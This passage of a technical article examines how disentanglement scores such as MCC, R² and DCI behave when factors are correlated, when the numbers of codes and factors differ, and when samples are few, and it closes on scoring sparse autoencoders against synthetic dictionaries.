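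A linear probe avoids the dip because each factor is an exact multiple of its own code, so that code alone gives a perfect fit and the probe gives the other code no weight. Their explanation is wrong. They argue that z and z³ are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian, so neither helps to predict the other, but the correlation is 0.775, as calculated earlier for the cubed codes.

T-MEX has more trouble with such links because it tests each factor while holding all the others fixed. Fixing z₂ also fixes its cube root z₁, so z₁ cannot vary and a code cannot show that it depends on z₁. The same is true of z₂ when z₁ is fixed. A fully flexible test would therefore miss both expected dependences and count two errors for a perfect encoder. It would count four errors for the resistor's four quantities, since any three of them determine the fourth.

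The mean score also depends on which factors the benchmark lists. Suppose temperature and current vary independently, resistance is a linear function of temperature, and an encoder keeps only temperature. Its mean R² is 0.5 if the benchmark lists temperature and current, but 0.67 if it also lists resistance. The encoder has lost the same information in both cases. It is best to average over a set of factors that can vary freely and report the dependent quantities separately.

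### Trained models and scoring on independent factors

With constructed codes, only the score can go wrong. When a model trains on correlated data, the correlation can also change what the model learns. Träuble et al. (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied 4,260 models trained with prominent disentanglement methods and found that the models learned the correlations in the data and reproduced them in their codes. Weak supervision during training or correcting a trained model with a few labels could remove this effect.

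They correlated a pair of factors by changing how often each combination appeared in training:

p(z₁, z₂) ∝ exp(−(z₁ − αz₂)²/(2s²)),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A small s makes combinations far from the diagonal rare, while the other factors remain uniform. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, report that in this study the DCI score revealed when a model had mixed two factors, whereas most other scores missed it. This agrees with the constructed example, where D stayed at 0.61 while MCC rose to 0.99.

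A high score on correlated data may thus reflect either the encoder or the correlation. Leemann and colleagues separate the two by training on the correlated data but computing the scores on samples from the full data set, in which the factors are independent. The effect of this change on four simple encoders is easy to calculate for two standard Gaussian factors:

| Encoder and score | Scored at ρ = 0.9 | Scored on independent factors |
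|---|---|---|
| Each code adds half of the other factor: MCC | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Rotation by 45°: MCC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| One factor copied, the other lost: R² for the lost factor | 0.81 | 0 |
| A single code for the sum of both: R² for each factor | 0.95 | 0.5 |

A model might plausibly learn the last encoder. If two factors nearly always change together, a single code summarizes both efficiently, and a model gains little in training by separating them. Only samples with unusual combinations of the factors show what the code leaves out.

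When scores are computed on independent samples, correlation in the test data cannot cause a decline. Leemann and colleagues trained β-VAEs on 3D Shapes with one correlated pair of factors, the colours of the floor and the background. The DCI score began to fall only when the correlation exceeded about 0.5. They also applied linear ICA to the codes of a trained image classifier. The DCI score of the result was 0.65 without correlation and 0.31 under a strong correlation (s = 0.2). One of their own methods, which looks for directions that affect separate parts of the image and so does not need independence, scored 0.37 without correlation and 0.39 with it.

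The remedy requires a data set that contains the unusual combinations of factors, or a generator that can produce them. A full grid contains them, and any simulator that lets the user set the factors can produce them. Labelled collections of natural images often lack them, and in that case regressing the codes on the factors, or using T-MEX, is the better option.

On independent samples, an encoder that has rarely seen a large disc on the left may process it badly, so a low score could come from poor extrapolation instead of mixing. Computing the scores on both distributions helps to separate these cases. If a flexible probe trained on the independent samples still predicts every factor well while MCC is low, the codes retain the information but are mixed or nonlinear. If the probe's R² is also low, the encoder has lost information on those images, and the evaluator should check whether the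 errors are concentrated in the combinations that were rare in training.

This method does not work when some factors determine others. For example, an evaluator cannot draw voltage independently of current and resistance without breaking Ohm's law. A simulator could render a spring whose compression does not match the load, but the encoder would then be judged on scenes that violate the rules of its training data. For such benchmarks, the evaluator can resample only the freely varying factors and compute the rest from them.

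## When the numbers of codes and factors differ

Most identifiability theorems assume one code per factor, m = d. In practice the numbers often differ, because nobody knows how many factors underlie natural data, and a pretrained network's designers have already fixed its number of codes. Chen and colleagues note that learned representations often contain redundant or noisy codes alongside the essential ones. A mismatch affects each score differently. The matching in MCC leaves some factors or codes unmatched, R² depends only on the information the codes contain together, and D depends on which codes the probe happens to use.

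### Too few codes

Suppose a benchmark has ten independent factors and an encoder returns a single code, an exact copy of the first factor. The matching produces one pair, with a correlation of 1. MCC is therefore 1 if one averages over the matched pairs, but 0.1 if one divides by the number of factors. The mean R² is also 0.1. (As shown earlier, D is 1 or 0 for this encoder, depending on how one normalises the importances.)

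As noted earlier, Joshi and colleagues average over the matched pairs. They treat the resulting perfect scores as a weakness of MCC, but dividing by d removes it. Chen and colleagues do divide by d. Their formula gives every factor its own code, so it presupposes at least as many codes as factors. The natural extension to fewer codes counts each unmatched factor as zero, and then

MCC over all factors = (m/d) × MCC over matched pairs, for m < d.

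A reader who knows m and d can convert one version into the other, but only if the paper states which version it reports. Sometimes the version follows from the software and nobody chose it. SciPy's matching routine accepts a table with more factors than codes and returns one pair per code, so a script that takes the mean of the selected correlations divides by the number of pairs.

When a paper doesn't name its convention, an MCC above m/d rules out matching codes to factors one-to-one and dividing the total by d. In *MOSAIC*, Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026) report an MCC of 0.769 for four codes on data with six factors. Four pairs divided by six factors could give at most 0.67, so they must have averaged over pairs or let several factors share a code. The value is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.90 to 0.91 they report for six to twelve codes.

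The choice of divisor matters most when there are many factors. In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues fixed the encoder at three codes and kept adding factors. MCC stayed constant, while R² and D fell. They describe the added factors as duplicates, but a probe could perfectly predict an exact duplicate of an encoded factor, so the added factors probably contained new information. Averaging over pairs is reasonable for a claim that the codes match the factors they are paired with, if the paper reports m/d next to the score. A claim to have recovered all the factors requires dividing by d.

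As mentioned earlier, an encoder that copies m of d independent factors has a mean R² of m/d. The same is true of any linear encoder with m non-redundant codes, even if every code mixes every factor. When standardised codes are uncorrelated, a factor's linear R² is the sum of its squared correlations with the codes. Each code's squared correlations with all the factors add up to 1, so the R² values of the d factors add up to m. This total is the same for correlated codes, because one can replace them with uncorrelated combinations that carry the same information.

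The following two encoders have two codes for three independent factors: position z₁, size z₂ and colour z₃. D uses absolute linear weights.

| Codes | MCC over pairs | MCC over factors | Mean linear R² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃)/√6 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The first encoder has lost colour, and the second has lost a third of the variance of every factor. Their mean R² is the same, but the first encoder's R² values for the individual factors are 1, 1 and 0, while the second's are all 0.67.

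### Four encoders with surplus codes

With more codes than factors, every factor has a matching code and the two versions of MCC agree. Some evaluators still prefer to match equal numbers of codes and factors. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) adds channels of Gaussian noise to the factors until the numbers are equal, then averages over the true factors only. If the average included the noise channels, a perfect encoder with ten codes for five factors would score only a little over 0.5.

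There is less agreement on what should count as recovery. Joshi and colleagues require that some subset of the codes, one for each recovered factor, meet the usual definition, and they ignore the rest. For Eastwood and colleagues, the ideal is one code per factor with all surplus codes dead, so even a harmless copy departs from it.

The table compares four encoders. In the first three, the factors are position z₁ and size z₂, which are independent standard Gaussians. In the fourth, the factors are two independent angles, θ₁ and θ₂, uniform over the full circle. D uses the absolute weights of a Lasso probe with a very small penalty. The last column gives the mean R² when a flexible probe predicts each code from its best single factor.

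| Codes | MCC | R², linear | R², flexible | D | Code from one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: z₁, z₁, z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean codes and a mixture: z₁, z₂, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Mixtures only: 0.94z₁ ± 0.34z₂, 0.94z₂ ± 0.34z₁ | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Spread codes: sin θ₁, cos θ₁, sin θ₂, cos θ₂ | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D is 1 in every row, although the second encoder has one mixed code and the third has nothing else.

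For copies, D = 1 is correct, and C reflects the duplication. If the probe divides the importance for position evenly between the two copies, C for position falls to 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37. Of the surplus codes that Joshi and colleagues tested, only plain copies left all scores stable. Those scores can't include MIG, which is 0 when every factor has two exact copies.

In the second row, neither the matching nor the probe uses the mixed code. C is also 1, so the encoder has perfect D, C and I scores. Eastwood and colleagues' theorem linking these scores to recovery requires equal numbers of codes and factors. With surplus codes, the same reasoning covers only the codes the probe uses, and the others can contain anything. This is enough for someone who knows which codes are clean, but not for someone who picks a code and assumes it represents one factor. InfoM, which weights every code equally,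 is 0.67.

### Why more mixtures can raise the scores

In the third row, the D of 1 is a false positive. A Lasso probe prefers the smallest total weight that predicts the factor. By adding the two codes that consist mostly of position, it cancels size and recovers position exactly:

z₁ = [(0.94z₁ + 0.34z₂) + (0.94z₁ − 0.34z₂)] / (2 × 0.94).

The total weight is 1.06, whereas combining one mostly-position code with one mostly-size code would require 1.28. The probe therefore uses the first pair only for position and, for the same reason, the second pair only for size, even though every code mixes both factors.

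If the encoder had only 0.94z₁ + 0.34z₂ from one pair and 0.94z₂ − 0.34z₁ from the other, it would be the 20-degree rotation from the DCI section, with a D of 0.16. Adding the other two codes raises D to 1, even though they are no less mixed than the first two. The increase comes entirely from the Lasso penalty. A linear probe that minimises the sum of squared weights would use all four codes to predict each factor, and D would stay at 0.16.

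MCC can rise too, because a larger collection of mixtures is more likely to include one that correlates strongly with a given factor by chance. With ten random mixtures of five independent factors, the best code for a factor has an average correlation of 0.77 with it, and this average rises to 0.90 with 50 mixtures. These correlations are real, so collecting more samples does not remove them.

### One factor spread over several codes

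The last row of the table concerns information that no single code holds. Its scores of 0.78 and 0.61 are the same as for the circular hues earlier. To derive them, let θ be uniform between −π and π. The average of θ sin θ is 1, the variance of θ is π²/3 and the variance of sin θ is 1/2, so

corr(θ, sin θ) = 1/√(π²/3 × 1/2) = √6/π ≈ 0.78.

The cosine doesn't improve a linear probe's prediction of the angle, so the probe explains 6/π² ≈ 0.61 of the variance using the sine alone. Using ranks doesn't help either, since Spearman's correlation between the sine and the angle is 0.75. A flexible probe has an R² close to 1, with errors only near the jump from π to −π.

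Some spread codes have no correlation with their factor. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a voltage V = √(a₁² + a₂²), where a₁ and a₂ are the codes. If the point (a₁, a₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, each code averages zero at every voltage. The correlations and the linear R² are then zero, although the two codes together determine V exactly.

Another way to spread a factor is to divide its range into k intervals and give each interval a code that is 1 when the factor lies inside it and 0 otherwise. For a uniform factor and equal intervals, the codes for the two outermost intervals correlate best with the factor, at √(3(k − 1))/k. A linear probe can assign each interval its midpoint, which explains 1 − 1/k² of the factor's variance.

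| Intervals per factor | MCC | R², linear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

As the number of intervals grows, the codes represent the factor more precisely, so R² rises. MCC falls because each code covers a smaller part of the range. D stays at 1 because each code represents only one factor. With five factors and ten intervals each, C is 0.41 if the probe uses each factor's ten codes equally.

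Whether the low MCC is an error depends on how recovery is defined. Joshi and colleagues call it a structural failure of the score, but the definition in their main text requires one code per recovered factor. The sine and cosine do not provide this, so the low MCC is correct under that definition. Their appendix allows a function that combines several codes into one factor, and by that standard the low MCC is a false negative.

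### What happens as the number of codes grows

Joshi and colleagues tested these cases with their constructed codes and independent factors. With 20 factors, 40 codes and 1,600 samples, MCC and D still gave mixed encoders lower scores than clean ones. They then increased the number of codes, using five factors and 1,000 samples. Their description of the experiment covers up to three codes per factor, but they report results for up to ten.

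For spread codes, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while D stayed near 1. The paper attributes the fall in MCC to each code containing less information, which agrees with the calculation for intervals. However, the two-code case uses sine and cosine, while the cases with more codes use intervals, so part of the fall may come from the change of encoding. The reported values are also hard to reproduce. Sine and cosine give 0.78 for an angle that is uniform over the full turn and 0.92 for a standard Gaussian factor, and ten equal intervals give 0.52 for a uniform factor. The paper doesn't derive either 0.85 or 0.65.

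For linear mixtures, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the codes determined the same number of factors and the equivalence class was affine recovery throughout. Joshi and colleagues warn that such a rise could mislead a comparison of models, but they do not explain it. The example with four mixtures suggests why D might rise. With more codes available, a sparse probe can choose a separate group for each factor, and D then scores each group as specialised. Decision trees could behave similarly, because they split first on the code that best separates the factor's values. The importance matrices would show whether this happened.

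R² collapsed in a third case, where the encoder had one nonlinear code per factor plus a growing number of nonlinear mixtures, such as the product of two factors. The paper doesn't explain this collapse either. With unlimited samples, extra codes cannot lower the best achievable R², because a probe can give them zero weight, so the collapse must come from fitting the probe on only 800 samples. Products and powers of factors occasionally take extreme values, and a few of these in the test set can dominate the squared error.

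This may also be why the paper contradicts itself about R². Its overview figure lists R² as robust to surplus codes, but its summary table lists it as failing. Under the paper's criterion, a score passes if the effect of surplus codes vanishes as the sample grows, so R² would pass in this experiment with enough samples. A user with 1,000 samples still has reason to treat R² as not robust, as the table does.

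### Selecting the best codes

Chen and colleagues propose an *over-complete MCC* for encoders with surplus codes. The evaluator selects the d codes that best match the factors and computes the ordinary MCC on them. Selecting the codes by the best total matching gives the same score as the ordinary formula, which already chooses the best d of m codes. Ranking the codes individually can give a different score. Suppose two codes copy position exactly and a third has a correlation of 0.8 with size. Individual ranking selects both copies of position, leaving size without a code, and gives an MCC of 0.5. The best matching uses one copy and the third code and gives 0.9. A paper that reports an over-complete MCC should therefore describe the selection method.

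Selection removes dead codes, copies and noise, which is usually what the evaluator wants, but it also removes mixtures. An encoder with five clean codes and 95 mixtures of the five factors scores 1, the same as an encoder with only the five clean codes. Selection doesn't help when a factor is spread over several codes, because it still allows only one code per factor.

The selection also relies on the true factors, which nobody has in an application. *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models* (2019) first discards unused latent variables by criteria that do not involve the true factors, and only then matches the rest to those factors. The resulting score better reflects what users could find themselves.

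The same study includes an experiment on sparse coding, which represents data as combinations of a few columns from a learned matrix. The true matrix had 24 columns, and the researchers trained models with 24 and with 48. The larger models recovered more of the true columns, recovered all of them in more runs, and had a lower total matching error. The number of recovered columns is the stronger evidence, because adding columns to a fixed matrix, even random ones, can lower the matching error but never raise it.

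Selecting codes, like matching them to factors, requires data separate from the data used for scoring. Otherwise, some of the selected codes may match a factor only by chance. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) fits the matching on half of the samples and reports MCC on the other half. When there are more codes than factors, the first half should also be used to select the codes. Separate data does not lower the score of the best of 50 random mixtures, because its correlation of about 0.90 with a factor is just as high on new samples.

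### Controls for surplus codes

Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing the encoder with a version that has as many codes as factors, to detect an advantage that comes only from the number of codes. If D is 0.8 with 50 codes and 0.4 with five, the higher value is weak evidence of disentanglement. But the smaller encoder may be worse for other reasons. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that larger encoders may be easier to train, and their autoencoder with seven codes for seven factors was less informative than the one with ten codes.

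An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by constructing a reference from random linear mixtures of the true factors instead of training one. With the same m, d, n and probe as the encoder under test, these mixtures show what D and MCC an entirely mixed representation of that size would get. Training encoders of several sizes also helps. The MCC that Fan and colleagues report barely changes between six and twelve codes, so the extra codes gave their encoder no visible advantage.

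When a factor is spread over several codes, the evaluator can match groups of codes, rather than single codes, to factors. Gamella and colleagues describe this procedure for CITRIS, one of the methods tested on the light tunnel. The model learns during training which codes belong to which factor, and may leave some codes unassigned. A neural network then predicts each factor from each group separately. This produces a table of R² values like the one described earlier for blocks of factors, as well as Spearman correlations.

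A group that contains the sine and cosine of one angle passes this test, with an R² near 1 for that angle and 0 for the other. The four mixtures fail it because the two mostly-position codes recover position from their sum and size from their difference, so R² is 1 for both factors. The table thus shows the mixing that D doesn't detect. The table should also have a row for the unassigned codes, because a high R² there means that the groups leave out codes that carry information about a factor. If the encoder doesn't supply the groups, the evaluator has to form them on separate data, as when selecting single codes.

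Reporting R² beside MCC is the easiest control. In tests by Chen and colleagues on a CausalVerse scene where a ball rolls across a table and up a slope, Contrastive Learning had an MCC of 0.29 and an R² of 0.96. So the codes contain nearly all the information about the factors, but the two scores don't show whether codes mix several factors, factors are spread over several codes, or codes are nonlinear functions of single factors.

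The list of factors can also cause such a gap, as in the spring scene. The ball scene has seven factors, but only the ball's initial speed, its roughness and the angle of the slope vary freely. An encoder with a clean code for each of these three and no other active codes would have an MCC of 3/7, or 0.43, and a flexible R² of 1. Sufficient Change had an MCC of 0.44, the highest of the four unsupervised methods on this scene, and an R² of 0.96. These scores are consistent with an encoder that found the three free factors, but also with one that mixed all seven. Predicting each code from one factor at a time could distinguish the two cases.

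## Sample size and the score of a random encoder

With more codes than factors, the matching is also more likely to find a high correlation by chance. Even an encoder that outputs noise has an MCC above zero, and with few samples its score can look like partial recovery. Held-out R² doesn't have this problem, but with few samples it tends to be too low.

### The chance level of MCC

Suppose a *null encoder* returns m random numbers that are independent of the factors. Every true correlation is zero, but a correlation computed from n samples is essentially an average of n random products, so it typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, or 0.1 for n = 100. Taking absolute values makes all these errors positive, and the matching then favors the largest ones.

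For large n, the sample correlations are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that one of them exceeds t in absolute value then falls roughly as exp(−nt²/2), so among m codes about m · exp(−nt²/2) exceed t. This number equals one at

t = √(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The best of m noise codes therefore has a correlation of about this size with a given factor, and averaging over the factors gives an MCC of about the same size. Spearman correlations have the same spread under independence, so the formula applies to both versions of MCC.

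The table's last column gives the expected largest absolute correlation for one factor, calculated from the distribution of correlations for independent Gaussian codes.

| Codes m | Samples n | m/n | √(2 log m / n) | Expected largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

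The formula's value is slightly too high in all four cases. The MCC itself can be lower still, because two factors may share the same best code and the matching can assign that code to only one of them. With ten factors, ten codes and 100 samples, the expected MCC lies between about 0.15 and 0.19.

The formula breaks down with very few samples. For 4,096 codes and ten samples it gives 1.29, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Under the exact distribution, the largest correlation is about 0.92. Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017), in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, derive an approximation that also works for small n. They note that with a fixed number of samples, the largest chance correlation can get close to 1 if there are enough candidates.

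Chance matters when a factor has no good code, so the chance level should not be subtracted from every score. If a code's true correlation with its factor is 0.9, the estimate from 100 samples is typically off by only about 0.02, and noise codes rarely have a higher correlation with that factor. But suppose an encoder with 4,096 codes copies nine of ten independent factors, loses the tenth and fills the remaining codes with noise. With 500 samples, the matching pairs the lost factor with a noise code whose correlation is about 0.17, and MCC is 0.917 instead of 0.9.

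### The null-encoder experiment and the m/n rule

Joshi and colleagues scored null encoders whose codes were uniform random numbers, varying both the number of codes per factor (m/d) and the number of codes per sample (m/n). MCC rose with m/n and hardly changed with m/d. D was near zero with large samples but rose moderately at high m/n, especially with few codes per factor. R² stayed near zero throughout. Gaussian noise gave almost the same pattern. The version of MCC based on the randomised dependence coefficient did worst, and its inflation persisted as n grew. One likely reason is that computing the coefficient involves searching for the best functions, which adds to the selection that occurs when codes are matched to factors.

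From this experiment they derive a rule that MCC is unreliable once m/n reaches 0.1. Their formula doesn't support a rule based on this ratio, because the chance level it gives depends on log m and n. At m/n = 0.5, the chance level is 0.48 for ten codes but 0.05 for 4,096. It is also lower for 4,096 codes and 500 samples, where the ratio is 8.2, than for ten codes and 100 samples, where the ratio is 0.1.

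The rule can also be too lenient. It allows two codes and 25 samples, a ratio of 0.08, but with two factors the expected MCC of noise is about 0.2. The rule can be too strict as well. Joshi and colleagues warn about benchmarks with 64 codes and 500 samples, where the formula gives a baseline of 0.13. That baseline matters for a reported MCC of 0.3 but hardly for one of 0.9.

It is more useful to choose the sample size from the chance level one can tolerate. Keeping it below c requires about

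n = 2 log m / c²

samples. For c = 0.1, this is about 460 samples for ten codes and 1,660 for 4,096. Halving c quadruples the number.

#### The observed values

The scores that Joshi and colleagues observed are well above their formula:

| m/n | Formula | Observed MCC, m = d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

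The values in the formula column match ten codes with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples. The preprint doesn't state which sample sizes produced the observed values, and the ranges it gives for the experiments as a whole don't fit. With m = d and at most 20 factors, a ratio of 0.5 requires 40 samples or fewer, but the stated minimum is 50.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to small samples, where they say correlations have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The t-statistic computed from a correlation does have heavier tails, but the correlation itself does not. As Gong and colleagues note, the square of a chance correlation between Gaussian variables follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. The correlation therefore cannot exceed 1, and its tails are lighter than those of a Gaussian with the same variance.

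For ten codes and 20 samples, this distribution gives an upper limit of 0.42 on the expected MCC, as listed in the first table. At the same ratio, the limit is 0.51 for five codes and ten samples and 0.67 for two codes and four samples, both still below 0.83. Ordinary Pearson correlations on all n samples therefore cannot explain the 0.83 at m/n = 0.5 for any encoder with at least two codes.

The experiment may have computed correlations only on the 20% of samples reserved for testing. Twenty samples would then leave four for testing, and the expected MCC for four samples and ten codes is roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The same assumption fits the value at m/n = 0.2, but it predicts a slightly higher value than observed at m/n = 0.1 and exactly 1 at m/n = 1, where only two test samples would remain. Without the original sample sizes, the observed values should not be used as general chance levels.

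### Why R² stays near zero and D may not

Chance fits to the training data lower R² on new samples, as in the earlier example with 50 noise codes. The drop is small when the training samples far outnumber the codes. With ten noise codes, an ordinary linear probe has an expected test R² of about −0.15 when trained on 80 samples and about −0.03 when trained on 400. A penalty on the weights pulls the predictions towards the mean and brings the score closer to zero.

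Overfitting also lowers the R² of good encoders. Suppose 50 codes linearly explain 90% of a factor's variance. A linear probe trained on unlimited data has an R² of 0.9, but one trained on 100 samples has about twice the squared error, so its R² is about 0.8. Small samples therefore tend to produce false positives with MCC and false negatives with R².

D has no such protection, because it uses the probe's importances whether or not the probe predicts anything. If a Lasso probe selects one noise code for size and a different one for position, each code appears to specialise in one factor, and D is 1. Joshi and colleagues also attribute inflated D scores to a few codes that the probe selects by chance. Multiplying each factor's importances by its test R², as suggested earlier for lost factors, removes most of this effect.

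### How many samples each score needs

A score may be near its chance level for noise but still too unstable to rank real encoders. Joshi and colleagues therefore also scored constructed encoders for five factors with 50 to 5,000 samples. MCC was stable by about 100 samples in most cases. D needed about 500 to stabilize and varied widely below 200, particularly for mixed or nonlinear codes. R² was the least stable score for nonlinear codes, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 at 50 samples. Their implementations of MIG, InfoM and T-MEX returned no valid number at 50 samples.

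D needs more data than MCC partly because it depends on many importances that should be zero. If these are slightly above zero by chance, D drops noticeably, because entropy is sensitive to small shares. MCC uses only the matched correlations, which are easy to estimate when they are close to 1.

Studies of disentanglement scores have found that more samples are needed. Carbonneau and colleagues computed scores on the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples of a set of 100,000 and compared them with the score on the full set. Nearly all the scores were reasonably accurate at 1,000 samples. The exceptions were their explicitness score and Z-max Variance, which needs many samples because it measures the variance of the codes within batches.

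*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) ran a similar comparison with ten random seeds and found that most scores converged at around 10,000 samples. DCI needed more samples than scores based on mutual information did. The two results are compatible if the second study required greater precision, because random error typically shrinks by a factor of about three when the sample grows tenfold.

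The ranking of trained models also becomes unreliable with little data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* computed each score twice and found similar rankings with 10,000 examples, but much less stable rankings with 100. R² and D therefore need at least a few hundred samples on simple benchmarks. For a particular encoder, the evaluator can halve the sample and check whether the score changes.

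### A procedure for small samples

The following steps establish what chance, the network's architecture and the training seed each contribute to a score:

1. Compute the score for a null encoder with the same m, d and n as the trained encoder, and repeat this with many independent draws.
2. Shuffle the pairing between factors and codes, and recompute the score to obtain a null distribution for the trained encoder itself.
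3. Choose the matching on one half of the data and compute the correlations on the other.
4. Score several untrained networks with the same architecture, on the same samples.
5. Repeat training with several seeds and report every score, or at least the mean and the spread.

The first step takes little compute and needs no trained model, so researchers can use it to help choose n before the experiment. But independent noise may represent real codes poorly. If many of the 4,096 codes are nearly identical, the matching has fewer distinct candidates and the true chance level is lower.

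Shuffling solves this problem by keeping the codes as they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed such a test for measures of similarity between two networks, and it carries over directly to MCC. The evaluator keeps each sample's factors together as a row and assigns the rows to the code vectors at random. This destroys the relation between factors and codes but preserves the dependence among the factors and among the codes. After K shuffles, with scores s₁, …, s_K, the p-value of the observed score s is

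p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ s) / (K + 1).

Gröger and colleagues use 200 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. They also rescale the score so that zero corresponds to a threshold τ, which chance exceeds at most 5% of the time:

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

If τ is 0.45, for example, an MCC of 0.60 becomes 0.27, while a perfect score remains 1.

Every shuffle must repeat the whole calculation, including the matching and any selection of codes. Gröger and colleagues show why in a similar case, where researchers compare all layers of two networks and report the highest similarity. For unrelated random layers, this maximum rose with the number of layers. Correcting each comparison separately before taking the maximum left some inflation, but repeating the selection in every shuffle removed it.

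Chance levels can also distort comparisons between models. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 image–text pairs, a common similarity measure correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After the measure was calibrated for chance, the correlation was 0.45. Wider and deeper models had scored higher partly because there were more opportunities for chance agreement.

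The test assumes that samples are interchangeable, but frames from the same video are not. A benchmark with 100 clips of 21 frames each has 2,100 frames but may contain little more information than 100 independent samples. The evaluator should therefore shuffle whole clips rather than individual frames, and assign whole clips to one half or the other in step 3.

If the signs also come from the first half, a null encoder's score in step 3 averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.045 for ten independent factors and 100 samples. Splitting the data therefore replaces an upward bias of at least 0.15 with a smaller random error. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores uses all of it.

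A result far above the null distribution shows only that the codes are not independent of the factors. An untrained network usually passes this test, because its random weights still carry information from the image to the codes. For example, a random rotation of ten independent factors has an MCC above 0.32 at any sample size. The gap between trained and untrained networks is therefore better evidence of learning, and the same comparison is useful for sparse autoencoders.

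Training seeds add variation that a larger evaluation sample cannot reduce. If five seeds give MCC values between 0.6 and 0.9, computing each value on a million samples will make the five numbers more precise but will not remove the differences between them. Reporting only the best seed is another form of selection, and a fair comparison with a second method then requires using the same number of seeds for both.

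## Scoring sparse autoencoders on synthetic dictionaries

A language model represents each piece of text, at each layer, as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites these activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Nobody knows the true directions inside a language model, so researchers also train SAEs on artificial activations built from directions they chose.

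Each factor i has a fixed direction v_i, a vector of length 1 with p entries, and a strength z_i that is zero in most samples and positive in the rest. The activation is the sum

x = z₁v₁ + … + z_d v_d + b,

where b is a constant vector. There are usually many more factors than dimensions (d > p), so the directions cannot all be at right angles and must overlap. This crowding is called *superposition*. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that language models store concepts in this way.

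The SAE computes its codes by multiplying x by a matrix, adding constants and setting small results to zero. It then reconstructs the activation as ẑ₁w₁ + … + ẑ_m w_m plus a constant, where w_j is the learned direction of code j. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction while limiting how many codes are active at once. (The SAE literature calls factors "features" and codes "latents".)

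### Two scores called MCC

An SAE can be compared with the truth in two ways. The MCC described so far correlates the values of the codes with the values of the factors. In work on synthetic dictionaries, "MCC" usually means something else, the average *cosine similarity* between learned and true directions after one-to-one matching. The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their entries. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define the score as

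MCC = (1/min(m, d)) · max_π Σ |w_j · v_π(j)|,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. The calculation uses only the two lists of directions and no samples, so it gives no information about when the codes are active.

Suppose all true directions are at right angles to each other, and every active factor has a strength of 1. The table compares three faulty SAEs. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision* (how often the factor is active when the code is) and *recall* (how often the code is active when the factor is). It is computed after pairing each code with the factor closest to it in direction.

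| SAE | MCC of directions | MCC of values | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact directions, but each code has three false activations for every correct one | 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Codes active at the right times, but each direction includes a second factor | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| A perfect SAE whose directions were shuffled among its codes | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the first and third rows, each factor is active in 1% of samples. A code that is active in all of those samples and in another 3% has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

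The second row can occur even when training works as intended. Suppose factor B is active in 80% of the cases where factor A is active, and never otherwise. The SAE has a code for A but none left for B. The squared error is smallest when the code's direction is the average activation when A is active, v_A + 0.8v_B. The cosine between this direction and v_A is 1/√1.64 = 0.78, although the code's values still equal those of A.

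In the third row, both versions of MCC are perfect because they use different pairings, one under which the directions match the factors and another under which the values do. F1 detects the fault because it uses directions to form the pairs and activity to score them. An evaluator who reports both versions of MCC should therefore use the same pairs for both.

Some studies keep the sign of the cosine instead of taking its absolute value. This is stricter and usually more sensible. Codes are never negative, so a code that points in the opposite direction to a factor cannot represent it.

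### The cosine that chance produces

Random directions also score above zero. If each learned direction can be matched with any of d true ones in p dimensions, the best absolute cosine for a random direction is about √(2 log d / p). This is the chance formula for correlations with the number of samples replaced by the number of dimensions, so more evaluation data cannot lower it.

For SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16 and the exact distribution gives 0.15. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also print a shortcut without the factor 2, which gives 0.11 and does not match their exact value.) An MCC of 0.6 on this benchmark is therefore far above chance, though the same score would mean much less in a toy example with eight dimensions.

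### SynthSAEBench

Earlier synthetic tests often used fewer than ten independent factors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger standard data set with three complications that they expect in language models:

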